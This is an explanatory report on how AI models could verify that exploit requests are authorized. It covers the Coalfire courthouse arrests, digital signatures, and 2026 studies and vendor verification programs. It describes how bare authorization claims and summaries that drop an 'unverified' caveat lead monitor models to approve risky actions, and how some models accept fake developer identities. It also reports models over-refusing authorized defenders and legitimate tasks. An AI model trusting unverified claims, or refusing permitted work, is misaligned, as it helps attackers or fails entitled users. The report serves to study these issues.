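# How an AI model could confirm that a dangerous request is authorized, and who checks the verifier

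## What makes a dangerous request authorized?

AI models that write software can also write exploits, which are code or procedures that use a software flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Criminals use exploits to break into systems. Defenders use them too, because trying an attack is often the surest way to learn whether it would work. Many organizations hire outside specialists for penetration tests, in which the specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A request for an exploit is therefore dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both defenders and attackers. Because refusing all such requests would fail defenders and granting them all would help attackers, a developer needs some way to tell which requests are authorized.

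Suppose someone asks a model to write a working exploit for a known flaw in a retailer's web server. A tester hired by the retailer and a thief who wants its customer records could send the same request and use the same code. Whether the request is authorized depends on three facts outside the message: who is asking, whether someone entitled to permit an attack on this server has done so, and whether this request falls within that permission.

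Each fact can hold while another fails. Suppose the retailer has hired a tester named Ruiz to attack its web server between Monday and Friday. If Ruiz asks on Wednesday for an exploit against that server, the request is authorized. If Ruiz asks that day for an exploit against the payroll system, the person and the permission are both genuine, but the permission doesn't cover that system. A thief who has copied Ruiz's paperwork can ask for the web server exploit on Wednesday and stay within the permission's terms, but the thief isn't Ruiz. Ruiz might also try to win a new customer by breaking into another shop's website unasked. Ruiz has ten years' experience and a clean record and would pass any identity check, but nobody has given permission for that attack. Permission can also be invalid because of who gave it, for example if the signed letter came from a marketing manager with no authority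 over the company's servers.

In security engineering, authentication means establishing who someone is. Authorization is permission to do a stated thing to a stated target, given by someone entitled to give it, and its scope is the set of targets, actions and dates it covers. A hotel clerk who looks at a guest's passport has authenticated the guest, but whether the guest may enter room 12 depends on the booking. AI developers' trusted access programs, which relax a model's safeguards for users the developer has vetted, have to address both who a user is and what that user may do, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one question for an answer to the other.

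### How people give permission for an attack

Before starting work, penetration testers get written permission from the system owner, the person or body with the authority to permit the tests. An engagement letter or service order forms the contract and describes the job. The rules of engagement specify which machines or buildings the testers may attack, by what methods, and on which dates and at what hours. Testers who enter buildings also carry a short letter of authorization, known in the trade as the "get out of jail free" letter, to show any guard or police officer who catches them. It lists the names and telephone numbers of people who can confirm the authorization.

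In a bug bounty, a company publishes terms under which outsiders may look for flaws in its products and claim a reward for reporting them. The terms usually list the websites and products open to testing, forbid certain methods (such as disrupting the service or copying customers' data), and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Because a public bounty invites almost anyone, the researcher's identity hardly matters, and authorization depends almost entirely on whether the testing stays within the published scope.

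These documents matter in criminal law because permission can determine whether an act on a computer is a crime. The main computer crime statute in the United States is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope Of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) quotes its central provision, which makes liable anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information.

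In *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a police sergeant did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he searched a license-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, and the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not break this law. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes the majority's name for its test, "a gates-up-or-down inquiry": a person either can or cannot access a given system, or a given area within it. On this reading, a good motive does not make up for missing permission. The Court left open whether only technical barriers count as closed gates or whether limits in contracts and policies count as well. That uncertainty matters to penetration testers, whose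 limits are mostly contractual. A tester who breaks into a server that the rules of engagement never mention is probably in much more trouble than one who attacks a listed server an hour after the permitted time.

### The Coalfire arrests

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the Colorado security firm Coalfire Labs to test its computers and buildings. The two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, were jailed and later sued. *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026) is one side's account, though much of it rests on police video. According to the filing, the rules of engagement named the Dallas County Courthouse as a target, allowed lockpicking and covered September 8 to 13. Court officials did not want local police to know in advance, and three of the officials signed a letter of authorization for the testers to carry.

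Shortly after midnight on September 11, the two testers found a courthouse door unlocked. They closed it, opened it again with a tool, set off the alarm and waited. At 12:41 they gave the first deputy their driver's licenses and the letter. A sergeant phoned Andrew Shirley, one of the people who had signed the letter, and he confirmed that it covered the situation. At 12:54 a deputy told the testers they were free to leave.

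Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and less than 45 seconds after reaching them he asked another officer to take them in. They spent about 20 hours in jail on burglary charges. A magistrate raised their bond from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said that nobody had told her the state had hired the men, and that she would have considered releasing them without bond if she had known. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reported that prosecutors dropped the charges on January 30, 2020.

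All three facts were disputed, and the challenge to identity was the weakest. Leonard testified that he doubted whether the officials named in the letter worked for the state until a court administrator he trusted vouched for them the next morning. DeMercurio and Wynn answer that he voiced no such doubt on any of the recordings, and that he conceded his office could have looked up the names that night.

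The dispute over scope had more substance. The contract forbade the testers to force doors open, and Leonard considered their use of a tool a breach, although the rules of engagement permitted lockpicking. One section set working hours of 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Mountain time, which Iowa does not use, but another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a nonpartisan summary of a state senate hearing, records that court officials said they had not authorized the midnight visit. They said that testing outside normal hours needed the branch's approval, that they knew of no request for it, and that they had expected the lockpicks to be used only on secured areas under the courts' control. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the branch had reviewed it. The Associated Press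 (2019) reported that an outside law firm that investigated for the courts found the language ambiguous and found no deception or ill intent on either side.

On the night, Leonard objected that the judicial branch had no right to authorize the test, and nobody ever fully settled the question. The courthouse held county offices as well as courtrooms, and the sheriff's office provided its security. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency, someone had told Coalfire during an earlier contract in 2015 that the branch did not control the courthouses, but may not have repeated this in 2019. The investigators thought the branch could probably manage security in the areas it oversaw, but could not say whether its authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. In the testers' favor, a judge chaired the courthouse security committee, and in 2017 the Iowa Supreme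 Court had banned weapons even from the public areas of courthouses, citing its constitutional power to supervise the courts.

The lawsuit might have produced an answer, but the parties settled days before trial (Goodin, 2026, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*). The testers had sued the county and the sheriff in 2021, and the case moved for a time to federal court. The judge there was inclined to agree that the judicial branch could control access to courthouses, but found it unclear how far it could do so without the consent of officials such as the sheriff (Kauffman, 2023, *Lawsuit over ‘authorized’ courthouse burglary bounces back to state court*). He ruled that the testers had no clearly established constitutional right to avoid arrest in such unusual circumstances, and returned their other claims to state court. In the settlement, reached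 on January 21, 2026, the county agreed to pay $600,000 in return for dismissal of the suit, according to the testers' lawyer (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*).

The two men see the settlement as proof that they were authorized. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they write that it "confirms what has been true from day one". The payment suggests that the county feared a jury, but no court has ruled on who could permit the break-in. Breached.Company's *A Chilling Precedent for Cybersecurity Professionals* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, reports that the county admitted no liability and that its current attorney promised to prosecute if the same thing happened again.

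Iowa's chief justice had changed the courts' practice within a month of the arrests. His order banned break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. It also required a lawyer to review every testing contract and the state court administrator to approve each one personally, with input from sheriffs and others. Under the review and approval requirements, people who might object can consider the question of entitlement before a test begins.

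Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that if a client's chief security officer asked for a test of certain internet addresses, his company would typically have accepted that as enough. He said it was now asking when a lawyer should also review the request. Ownership of a server can be as complicated as ownership of a courthouse. A company may rent the machine from a cloud provider, run a supplier's software on it and store a partner's data there, and the employee who signs the letter may not know how far the company's authority extends.

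### What a digital signature can prove

The deputies in Iowa checked a paper letter by calling a telephone number printed on it, but someone who forges a letter can also choose the number. A digital signature is a better check. The signer generates two related numbers, called keys, then keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a document, the signer's software reduces the text to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even a comma. The software then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the document, the signature and the public key can test whether they match.

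A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature methods, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the letter's fingerprint is 4. The signer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the recipient raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the fingerprint, so the signature is valid. If somebody had altered the letter so that its fingerprint became 5, the calculation would still give 4, and the mismatch would expose the change. Anyone can work out this private key by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, so that finding the factors should be impractical.

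A public key is a number, so the recipient needs a separate way to know whose it is. A certificate is a short document that links a name to a public key. A signing authority, a body whose digital signature others accept as proof of identity or permission, signs the certificate. Web browsers come with a list of such authorities. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks that a listed authority, or an intermediary certified by one, signed the site's certificate.

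A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact text. It does not prove that the text is true or that the signer is honest. A fraudulent shop can get a valid web certificate, because the most common kind shows only that the applicant controls the web address. The signer may also not be the key's owner, since a thief who copies a private key can make signatures that are indistinguishable from the owner's.

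If Shirley and his colleagues had signed their letter digitally, with certificates that named them as state court officials, a deputy with a suitable phone could have confirmed in seconds that they had signed it and that nobody had changed it since. This would have answered the sheriff's later doubt about whether they worked for the state. It would not have settled his claim that the courthouse belonged to the county, because the signers' power over the building was a question of Iowa law. It also would not have resolved the contradiction between the two clauses on working hours. Signed grants, which are machine-readable permissions that state their scope and carry the issuer's digital signature, have the same limit. Software can verify the signature and compare a request with the stated scope, but someone must first establish that the issuer had the right to give the permission.

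## Can a model tell from the conversation alone whether a request is authorized?

Most people who ask a model for help with security work type a sentence such as "I have been hired to test this server" and present no signed grant of authorization. Such requests are routine. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of penetration testers, found that 159 respondents (95.2%) had used tools based on language models in their testing during the previous year.

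A model that sees only the conversation cannot confirm a user's claim to be authorized. It can't telephone the retailer, look up who owns the server or check that the user is the person named in the contract. It may find evidence against authorization, such as the user mentioning a plan to sell the stolen records, but a careful thief will not reveal this.

### What a claim is worth

Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more common in one kind of case than in the other. In a made-up example, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests for an exploit are malicious. Suppose also that 60% of both honest and malicious users say they have permission, while 90% of honest users and 3% of malicious users can show a credential.

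| Requests | Honest | Malicious | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| User claims permission | 5,940 | 60 | 1% |
| User shows a credential | 8,910 | 3 | about 0.03% |
| User shows no credential | 990 | 97 | about 9% |

The claim does not change the risk. Having the credential cuts it by a factor of about 30, and lacking it raises the risk about ninefold. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step, by multiplying the odds that a request is malicious (here 1 to 99) by the ratio of the rate at which malicious users produce the evidence to the rate at which honest users do. For the claim, that ratio is 60/60, or 1. For the credential it is 3/90, so the odds fall to 1 to 2,970.

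Even among users without a credential, about 91% are honest in this example, so refusing them all would turn away ten honest people for each malicious one.

The rates can also change once people learn how a model responds. Anyone can type a claim, so if a model helped everyone who made one, nearly every malicious user would soon do so. If 90% of malicious users claimed permission and honest users stayed at 60%, a claim would raise the risk slightly, to 1.5%. A credential remains useful evidence only while it is hard to steal or forge.

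### A test that the model writes and marks

A model might try to check a user's unproven claim by asking questions. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examined this with five models: ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. The user claimed, without proof, to be one of the model's developers, and all five models declined to accept the claim. The user then asked the model to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers.

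Claude refused to set such a test because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT set one, but concluded that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. The other three models wrote a test, marked it and accepted the user as a developer. Qwen welcomed the user back and offered help with the code. The answers that persuaded them combined public documentation with detailed engineering explanations.

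The models had no recorded answers to check replies against, as a bank does when it asks a customer for a mother's maiden name. Mistral asked about undisclosed training data and private deployment details, but could judge only whether the replies sounded like a developer's. Harder questions would not help, because a stranger may have read leaked material or asked another model.

In the experiment, the false verdicts seem not to have given the user any extra access. Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether developer status changed what the user could see or do, and both answered that it did not. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a test of what the models would have released. Llama went further, claiming to see internal settings and making some statements that contradicted the setup of the computer it was running on. It still refused to give out server names, keys and other secrets.

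The study is small. It followed one basic script, gives one outcome per model rather than a success rate over many runs, and tested a claim to be a developer rather than a claim to have permission to attack something. Abbas and Xu warn that the real danger, which they did not observe, would come from software that copied such a verdict into a stored record, where another model might later read it as established fact.

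### How an unverified claim comes to look settled

Companies increasingly connect several models in a chain. One proposes an action, another summarizes the proposal, a third stores a shortened note, and a fourth, the monitor, reads the note and approves or refuses the action. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies what happens when a claim of authorization reaches the monitor without the warning that was attached to it.

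Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be proper only with verified permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company dashboard, and 16 harmless actions for comparison. Eleven monitor models judged them under four conditions. In the first, the note made no claim about authorization. In the second, it attributed the claim to another model and marked it "unverified". In the third, it stated only that the action was authorized. In the fourth, it marked the same statement "verified". The table shows how often five of the monitors approved the risky actions.

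| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

Without the warning, Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the risky actions instead of 5%, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 98% instead of 9%. Some monitors, such as Qwen2.5-3B, approved nearly everything whenever the note mentioned authorization, even with the warning. Most monitors approved actions about as often after a bare claim as after one marked "verified". That mark was only a word in the note, with no evidence behind it, so even a monitor that approved only marked claims would have approved one with a forged mark.

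The comparison removed a whole phrase, which contained both the word "unverified" and the attribution to another model. A further check suggests that the word "unverified" mattered more, at least for one monitor. In that check, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the note was marked only as "requester-reported" and 16% when it included the word "unverified".

The warning can disappear even without an attacker. Five models wrote 60 summaries, and 10% to 13% of them omitted it entirely. Shortening notes for storage was much worse. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the stored notes presented the authorization as fact. Hu then ran the complete chain with three monitors, which approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions when the warning was intact and 57% to 81% after summary and storage.

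With the warning intact, the three monitors also rejected between 47% and 100% of the harmless actions. They rejected none once the warning had been lost along the chain. The warning made them more cautious about everything, but no better at telling proper actions from improper ones.

Hu tried to fix this by instructing monitors to accept authorization only if the note marked it as verified. This removed the effect on two Qwen models, but it made the smallest Qwen model tested more vulnerable and led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many harmless requests marked as verified. A better summarizer helped only a little. It kept the wording of the warning 98% of the time, yet the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often put the authorization in the main clause and moved the caveat to the end. Hu recommends that software carry the verification status as separate data attached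 to the claim, but did not build such a system.

Most of these monitors were small or old. The nine open models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), far fewer than leading models have, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash is newer, and it showed the largest jump of the eleven.

### When stating permission leads to refusal

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite. It analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all released in 2024. Every request came from an authorized defender, so every refusal denied help to someone entitled to it.

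The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that did not. Attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", raised refusals more, from 11.2% to 30.5%. The models most often refused requests that had both, at 50.0%, compared with 28.7% for attack vocabulary alone. But judging by the published percentages, only about ten requests had both.

These comparisons are correlational. Students may have mentioned their authority mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous, so the danger rather than the mention could explain the refusals. To examine this, Campbell and colleagues used a model to remove the references to authorization from refused requests while keeping the technical task. The refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

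The rewording test makes it more likely that the mention itself contributed, but it doesn't isolate the mention's effect. In the one example they print, the rewritten request also changed the stated purpose, from training a team to improving the user's own skills. They also don't report resubmitting the refused requests unchanged as a control. Models often give different answers to the same question, so some of the refusals might have disappeared without any rewording.

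The measurements were also rough. Software counted a request as mentioning authorization if it contained any term on a list that included "our network", "pentest" and "competition", which a person can write without claiming permission. Another program, which detected refusals by their wording, labeled 50% of a sample of 200 responses as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The direction of the result may well be right, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

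Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or training may have taught the model to associate claims of authority with attempts to trick it. Attackers do make such claims, and the arithmetic above shows that suspicion would be reasonable if attackers made them more often than honest users do. The competition data can't settle whether that is the case, because the data include no attackers.

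### Why claims can push a model either way

A bare claim of authorization raised approval in Hu's experiment, but mentions of authorization went with more refusals in the competition data. Differences between the two settings could explain this. Hu's claims appeared in a note from inside the system and mostly concerned office and computer administration. The students made their claims directly, and many of the requests resembled attacks. A model could learn both to trust a flat statement in an internal note and to distrust a stranger who volunteers a justification.

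In Hu's data, both effects appear in a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. It approved 24% of the risky actions when the note didn't mention authorization, 5% when the note contained a claim marked as unverified, and 60% when it contained the same claim without that label. No version of the note included proof. In both studies, the models were reacting to wording that carried no information about whether anyone had given permission.

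Campbell and colleagues' comparison needs repeating on current models. The closest tests from 2026 measure slightly different things, but they show that newer models are also sensitive to words that prove nothing. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on real questions from a security forum. For 50 ambiguous questions, it compared a direct request with the same request after an invented conversation history that contained no evidence about the user. The models gave full help 75.3% of the time when asked directly, 57.8% after a history in which the assistant refused the same question, and 81.0% after one in which it agreed.

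*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused one request and accepted another that differed only in its introductory words. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test a login page. Claude Code refused, citing "no verifiable authorization". Refusing was right if the user was an impostor, but a real Wikipedia engineer could have sent the same message.

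Refusals were much rarer in the main tests by Jones and colleagues, who asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to test web pages that had planted flaws and appeared to belong to real government, healthcare, power or transport sites. Six of the eight refused at most 5% of the time. In a separate task, the models had to plan an assessment of genuine sites without attacking them. When asked afterwards why they had gone along with this task, they most often cited the scope stated in the prompt, which nobody had verified. Many also cited a defensive purpose that the prompt had never mentioned. After helping, Claude Opus 4.5 asked to see documents that proved authorization, but Jones and colleagues point out that a user could easily forge them.

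Linder and colleagues conclude that a model should set aside the user's stated purpose and judge the technical content of the request. Their framework rates a request on how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much skill the task requires, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Using it would make refusals more consistent and could limit the damage from a wrong guess. But the model would still give the retailer's tester and the thief the same answer, because they want the same code.

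### What changes when software supplies the permission

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model handles requests with and without outside information about permission. It used 135 pairs of office tasks at a fictional consulting firm. In one pair, a memo asks an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) to send out a client's contact list. The agent should comply in the half where a verified colleague wrote the memo and refuse in the half where an unverified outsider wrote it. Other pairs changed what the user had permission to do. A model passed a pair only if it handled both halves correctly.

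Ten leading models first received the tasks without any authorization data. This made the two requests in each pair identical, so a model could pass only if it happened to answer the same input in two different ways. The average pass rate was 5.8%. On 55% of the pairs, the models carried out both the authorized request and the unauthorized one.

The researchers then had the surrounding software label each document with its author and whether the system had verified that author, and add a list of what the user was allowed to do. The pass rate rose to 49%. The main remaining problem was that the models still failed to carry out 37% of authorized requests. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, even though the permission covered it. Siu and colleagues calculated that a perfect check outside the model, blocking every unauthorized action,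 would raise the pass rate only to 63%, because such a check cannot make the model carry out authorized requests.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a study of hiring software, found a similar gain on four recent models. An ordinary user asked the models to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist a job candidate. Without permission rules, the models complied 65% of the time. When the application supplied the user's real identifier and the prompt stated who could make exceptions, compliance fell to 6%. Users who merely typed that they were the administrator rarely succeeded, because the model could compare the claim with the identifier from the application. With these rules and the user's text clearly marked off, three of the four models granted every request from a genuine administrator.

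A clear statement of scope helps too. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compared models' decisions with and without a written scope on 143 actions outside the user's permission and 84 within it. Every model caught more of the forbidden actions when it had the written scope. But these scopes came from the test's answer key and were complete by design. A real scope may be as unclear as the working hours in the Coalfire contract.

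### Training a model to check permissions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, trained models to check permissions. Their method attaches labels to users, documents and tools. Software places the user's labels in the system prompt, the part of the input that the operator controls and the user can't edit directly. Before answering, the model has to write out what permission the request needs, what permission the user holds, and whether the two match.

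The model should answer if the user's labels include every label the request requires, and refuse otherwise. For example, a user with the labels "biology" and "cybersecurity" may ask a cybersecurity question, but not one that draws on a document labeled "chemistry".

Li and colleagues created training examples with three kinds of user: those with the right labels, those with the wrong ones, and members of the public with none. Examples of the first kind ended with a normal answer, and the rest ended with a refusal. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on these examples, training them further to reproduce the written check and the answer or refusal that followed from it.

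The trained models refused nearly 100% of unauthorized requests. On authorized ones, they usually performed about as well as models with ordinary fine-tuning. In tests of choosing the right action on a phone, for example, they scored 94.5% to 96.1%, compared with 95.2% to 95.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was larger for one model on exam questions from 57 subjects, where it scored 57.0%, about ten percentage points below the version with ordinary fine-tuning.

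The researchers also tried to persuade the models to break their rules on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, using methods such as appeals to authority and expert endorsement. No method succeeded more than 0.27% of the time for users with the wrong label. The same was true for users with no label, except on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, where the success rate reached 9.12%. All three models were small, at 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading ones.

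The training teaches a model to work out what permission a question needs and compare it with the permission it is told the user has, but not to check whether the user really has it. In a further experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues inserted contradictory permission information at different stages of the check, including the system prompt, and refusals of legitimate requests rose from 0% to 100%. This dependence on the information supplied would also help an attacker. If the software gave a thief the tester's label, the model would find a match and answer, as it was trained to do.

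The labels in these experiments were also broad. Each covered a subject, a document or a type of tool, whereas a penetration tester's permission covers particular machines and dates. A "cybersecurity" label would let Ruiz, the retailer's tester, ask for an exploit against the web server, but also against the payroll system or another shop's website. A finer label could list the permitted server and the days of the test, but someone would have to obtain those terms from the retailer, confirm that the retailer had the authority to set them, and attach them to the right user's account before the conversation began.

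## What do AI developers check before unlocking dangerous help?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run trusted access programs that do some of this checking. Before they relax a model's safeguards for security testing, they verify the user's identity and, for riskier kinds of help, whether the user's organization has a track record in security work. Under their published requirements, a tester like Ruiz doesn't have to name the retailer, the server or the dates.

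### How the programs began

OpenAI's program came first. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work, and ran it behind classifiers, programs that scan for signs of misuse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that such restrictions also hinder honest work. In its pilot, individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer restrictions, and a small number of organizations got more permissive models.

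On April 7, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let a small group of selected companies use an unreleased model called Claude Mythos to prepare their defenses (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). A week later, OpenAI announced that it would open its own program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) proposes objective criteria for access, such as identity verification and the "know your customer" checks that banks make, and rejects the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this plan with Anthropic's, which then covered only about 40 organizations.

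The two companies' programs have since become more alike. Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the original Cyber Verification Program, which took applications from security teams and reduced the safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for those that passed vetting. In August OpenAI reorganized its program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red. On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older program into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. Existing Glasswing members will move into the highest tier, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

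Security professionals have a strong reason to apply. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's generally available models are conservative and block most security work, including some that is harmless.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Every tier gives access to the same models, including the Mythos family, but the tiers differ in how much the safeguards allow. The details below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

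| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorized penetration tests, exploit development | Authorized tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
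| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A red team imitates attackers to test an organization's defenses. The Specialized tier is for red teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks banks use to pay one another. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for this tier, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access.

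What a user can obtain depends heavily on the access tier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a benchmark called CyScenarioBench. When the model was tested without access to the program, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. For tasks like these, the last effective safeguard is therefore the decision to admit an organization to the Red Team tier.

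Some activity is forbidden in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. A filter can look for the first five in the content of a request because they concern what an attack does, but the last rule applies only if users reveal their intent.

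### What each kind of applicant must show

Individuals, such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, can apply only for Defense Access. They must show a physical government-issued photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. All applicants describe their security work and how they'll use Claude.

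Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant really does offensive work, and Anthropic asks different applicants for different proof.

An in-house red team, which tests its own employer's systems, must show that the employer has a serious security program. It can do so with a current certificate from a recognized security audit, the security section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team also names its leader, gives its approximate size, and provides professional certifications, published research or a redacted report of an internal test as evidence of skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. Government red teams provide the same confirmation and evidence of skill, but don't need to prove that they have a security program.

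A penetration testing firm can qualify with one proof in its own name. This can be accreditation from a body such as CREST, which assesses testing companies, or full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association. It can also be a recent credit in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities for finding a flaw, or the authority to assign that catalog's reference numbers.

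Anthropic's list for testing firms doesn't include the confirmation that each test is authorized in advance. The omission is odd, because testing firms attack other people's computers, while in-house teams mostly attack their employer's. The tier still covers only authorized work, and the program's terms may spell out that duty further. But the evidence on the published list shows only that a testing firm is real and has some standing, and includes nothing about its next client.

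For Specialized Access, an organization must show that it is authorized to test the relevant types of system and explain what work it can't do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government. This is the closest the program comes to checking permission, but authority to test a type of system, such as flight software, is broader than permission to test one airline's computers next week.

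### A small firm's route to its first request

Suppose Ruiz works for a three-year-old testing firm with six employees. The firm has no accreditation, no membership in the international forum and no recent credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic requires firms like this to supply everything on a separate list: a business registration at least one year old, public information about their testing services, at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

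An administrator of the firm's account has to submit the application, and the account must be the type sold to businesses and software developers. The administrator signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal, chooses to verify as a business and goes through the identity checks. For supporting evidence, Anthropic prefers links to sources it can check independently, such as a public register or the certificate issuer's directory. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and that the name on each item must match the applicant's.

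Ruiz's firm links to its entry in the business register, its website and the two testers' certificates, and uploads last spring's contract with a client. Of these, only the contract concerns a system owner's permission, and that permission was for a job the firm has already finished. If the firm has blacked out the client's name, Anthropic's reviewer can't ask the client about the contract.

The firm also attests to security controls, including background checks on its staff, and accepts the program's terms. It can't change the application after submitting it. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that access while it waits. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm can reapply after seven days.

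The firm needs a second approval before it can test the retailer's server, because that is work for a customer. By default the program covers only internal use, meaning work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent work under a bug bounty's rules. To get the second approval, the firm registers its penetration testing as a "managed service", explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a security contact and the company officer who signs off. This review takes about a week.

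Under a managed service, only the firm's own staff may operate Claude, and the retailer may receive only finished work that they have reviewed. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the danger is greatest when a user can steer a model directly, and much lower when people can receive only a particular product, such as a patch. This rule doesn't establish whether the retailer owns the systems that the firm will attack. Anthropic requires approval for each service that a firm offers, but its guide mentions no approval for each customer.

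The administrator now has to turn on the access. In the account's control panel, they create a workspace (a separate area with its own members and settings), add testers from the team named in the application, and enable the program for that workspace. On Wednesday, Ruiz asks Claude for an exploit against the retailer's web server. The safeguards treat the request as one from an approved Red Team user, and Claude will probably help, though Anthropic warns that its filters still sometimes block permitted work.

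If Ruiz asks instead for an exploit against the payroll system, or against the website of a shop that never hired the firm, the request comes from the same workspace with the same approval. Claude may notice something suspicious in the conversation, and Anthropic monitors use for signs of abuse. But the software can't use the firm's status in the program to distinguish these three requests.

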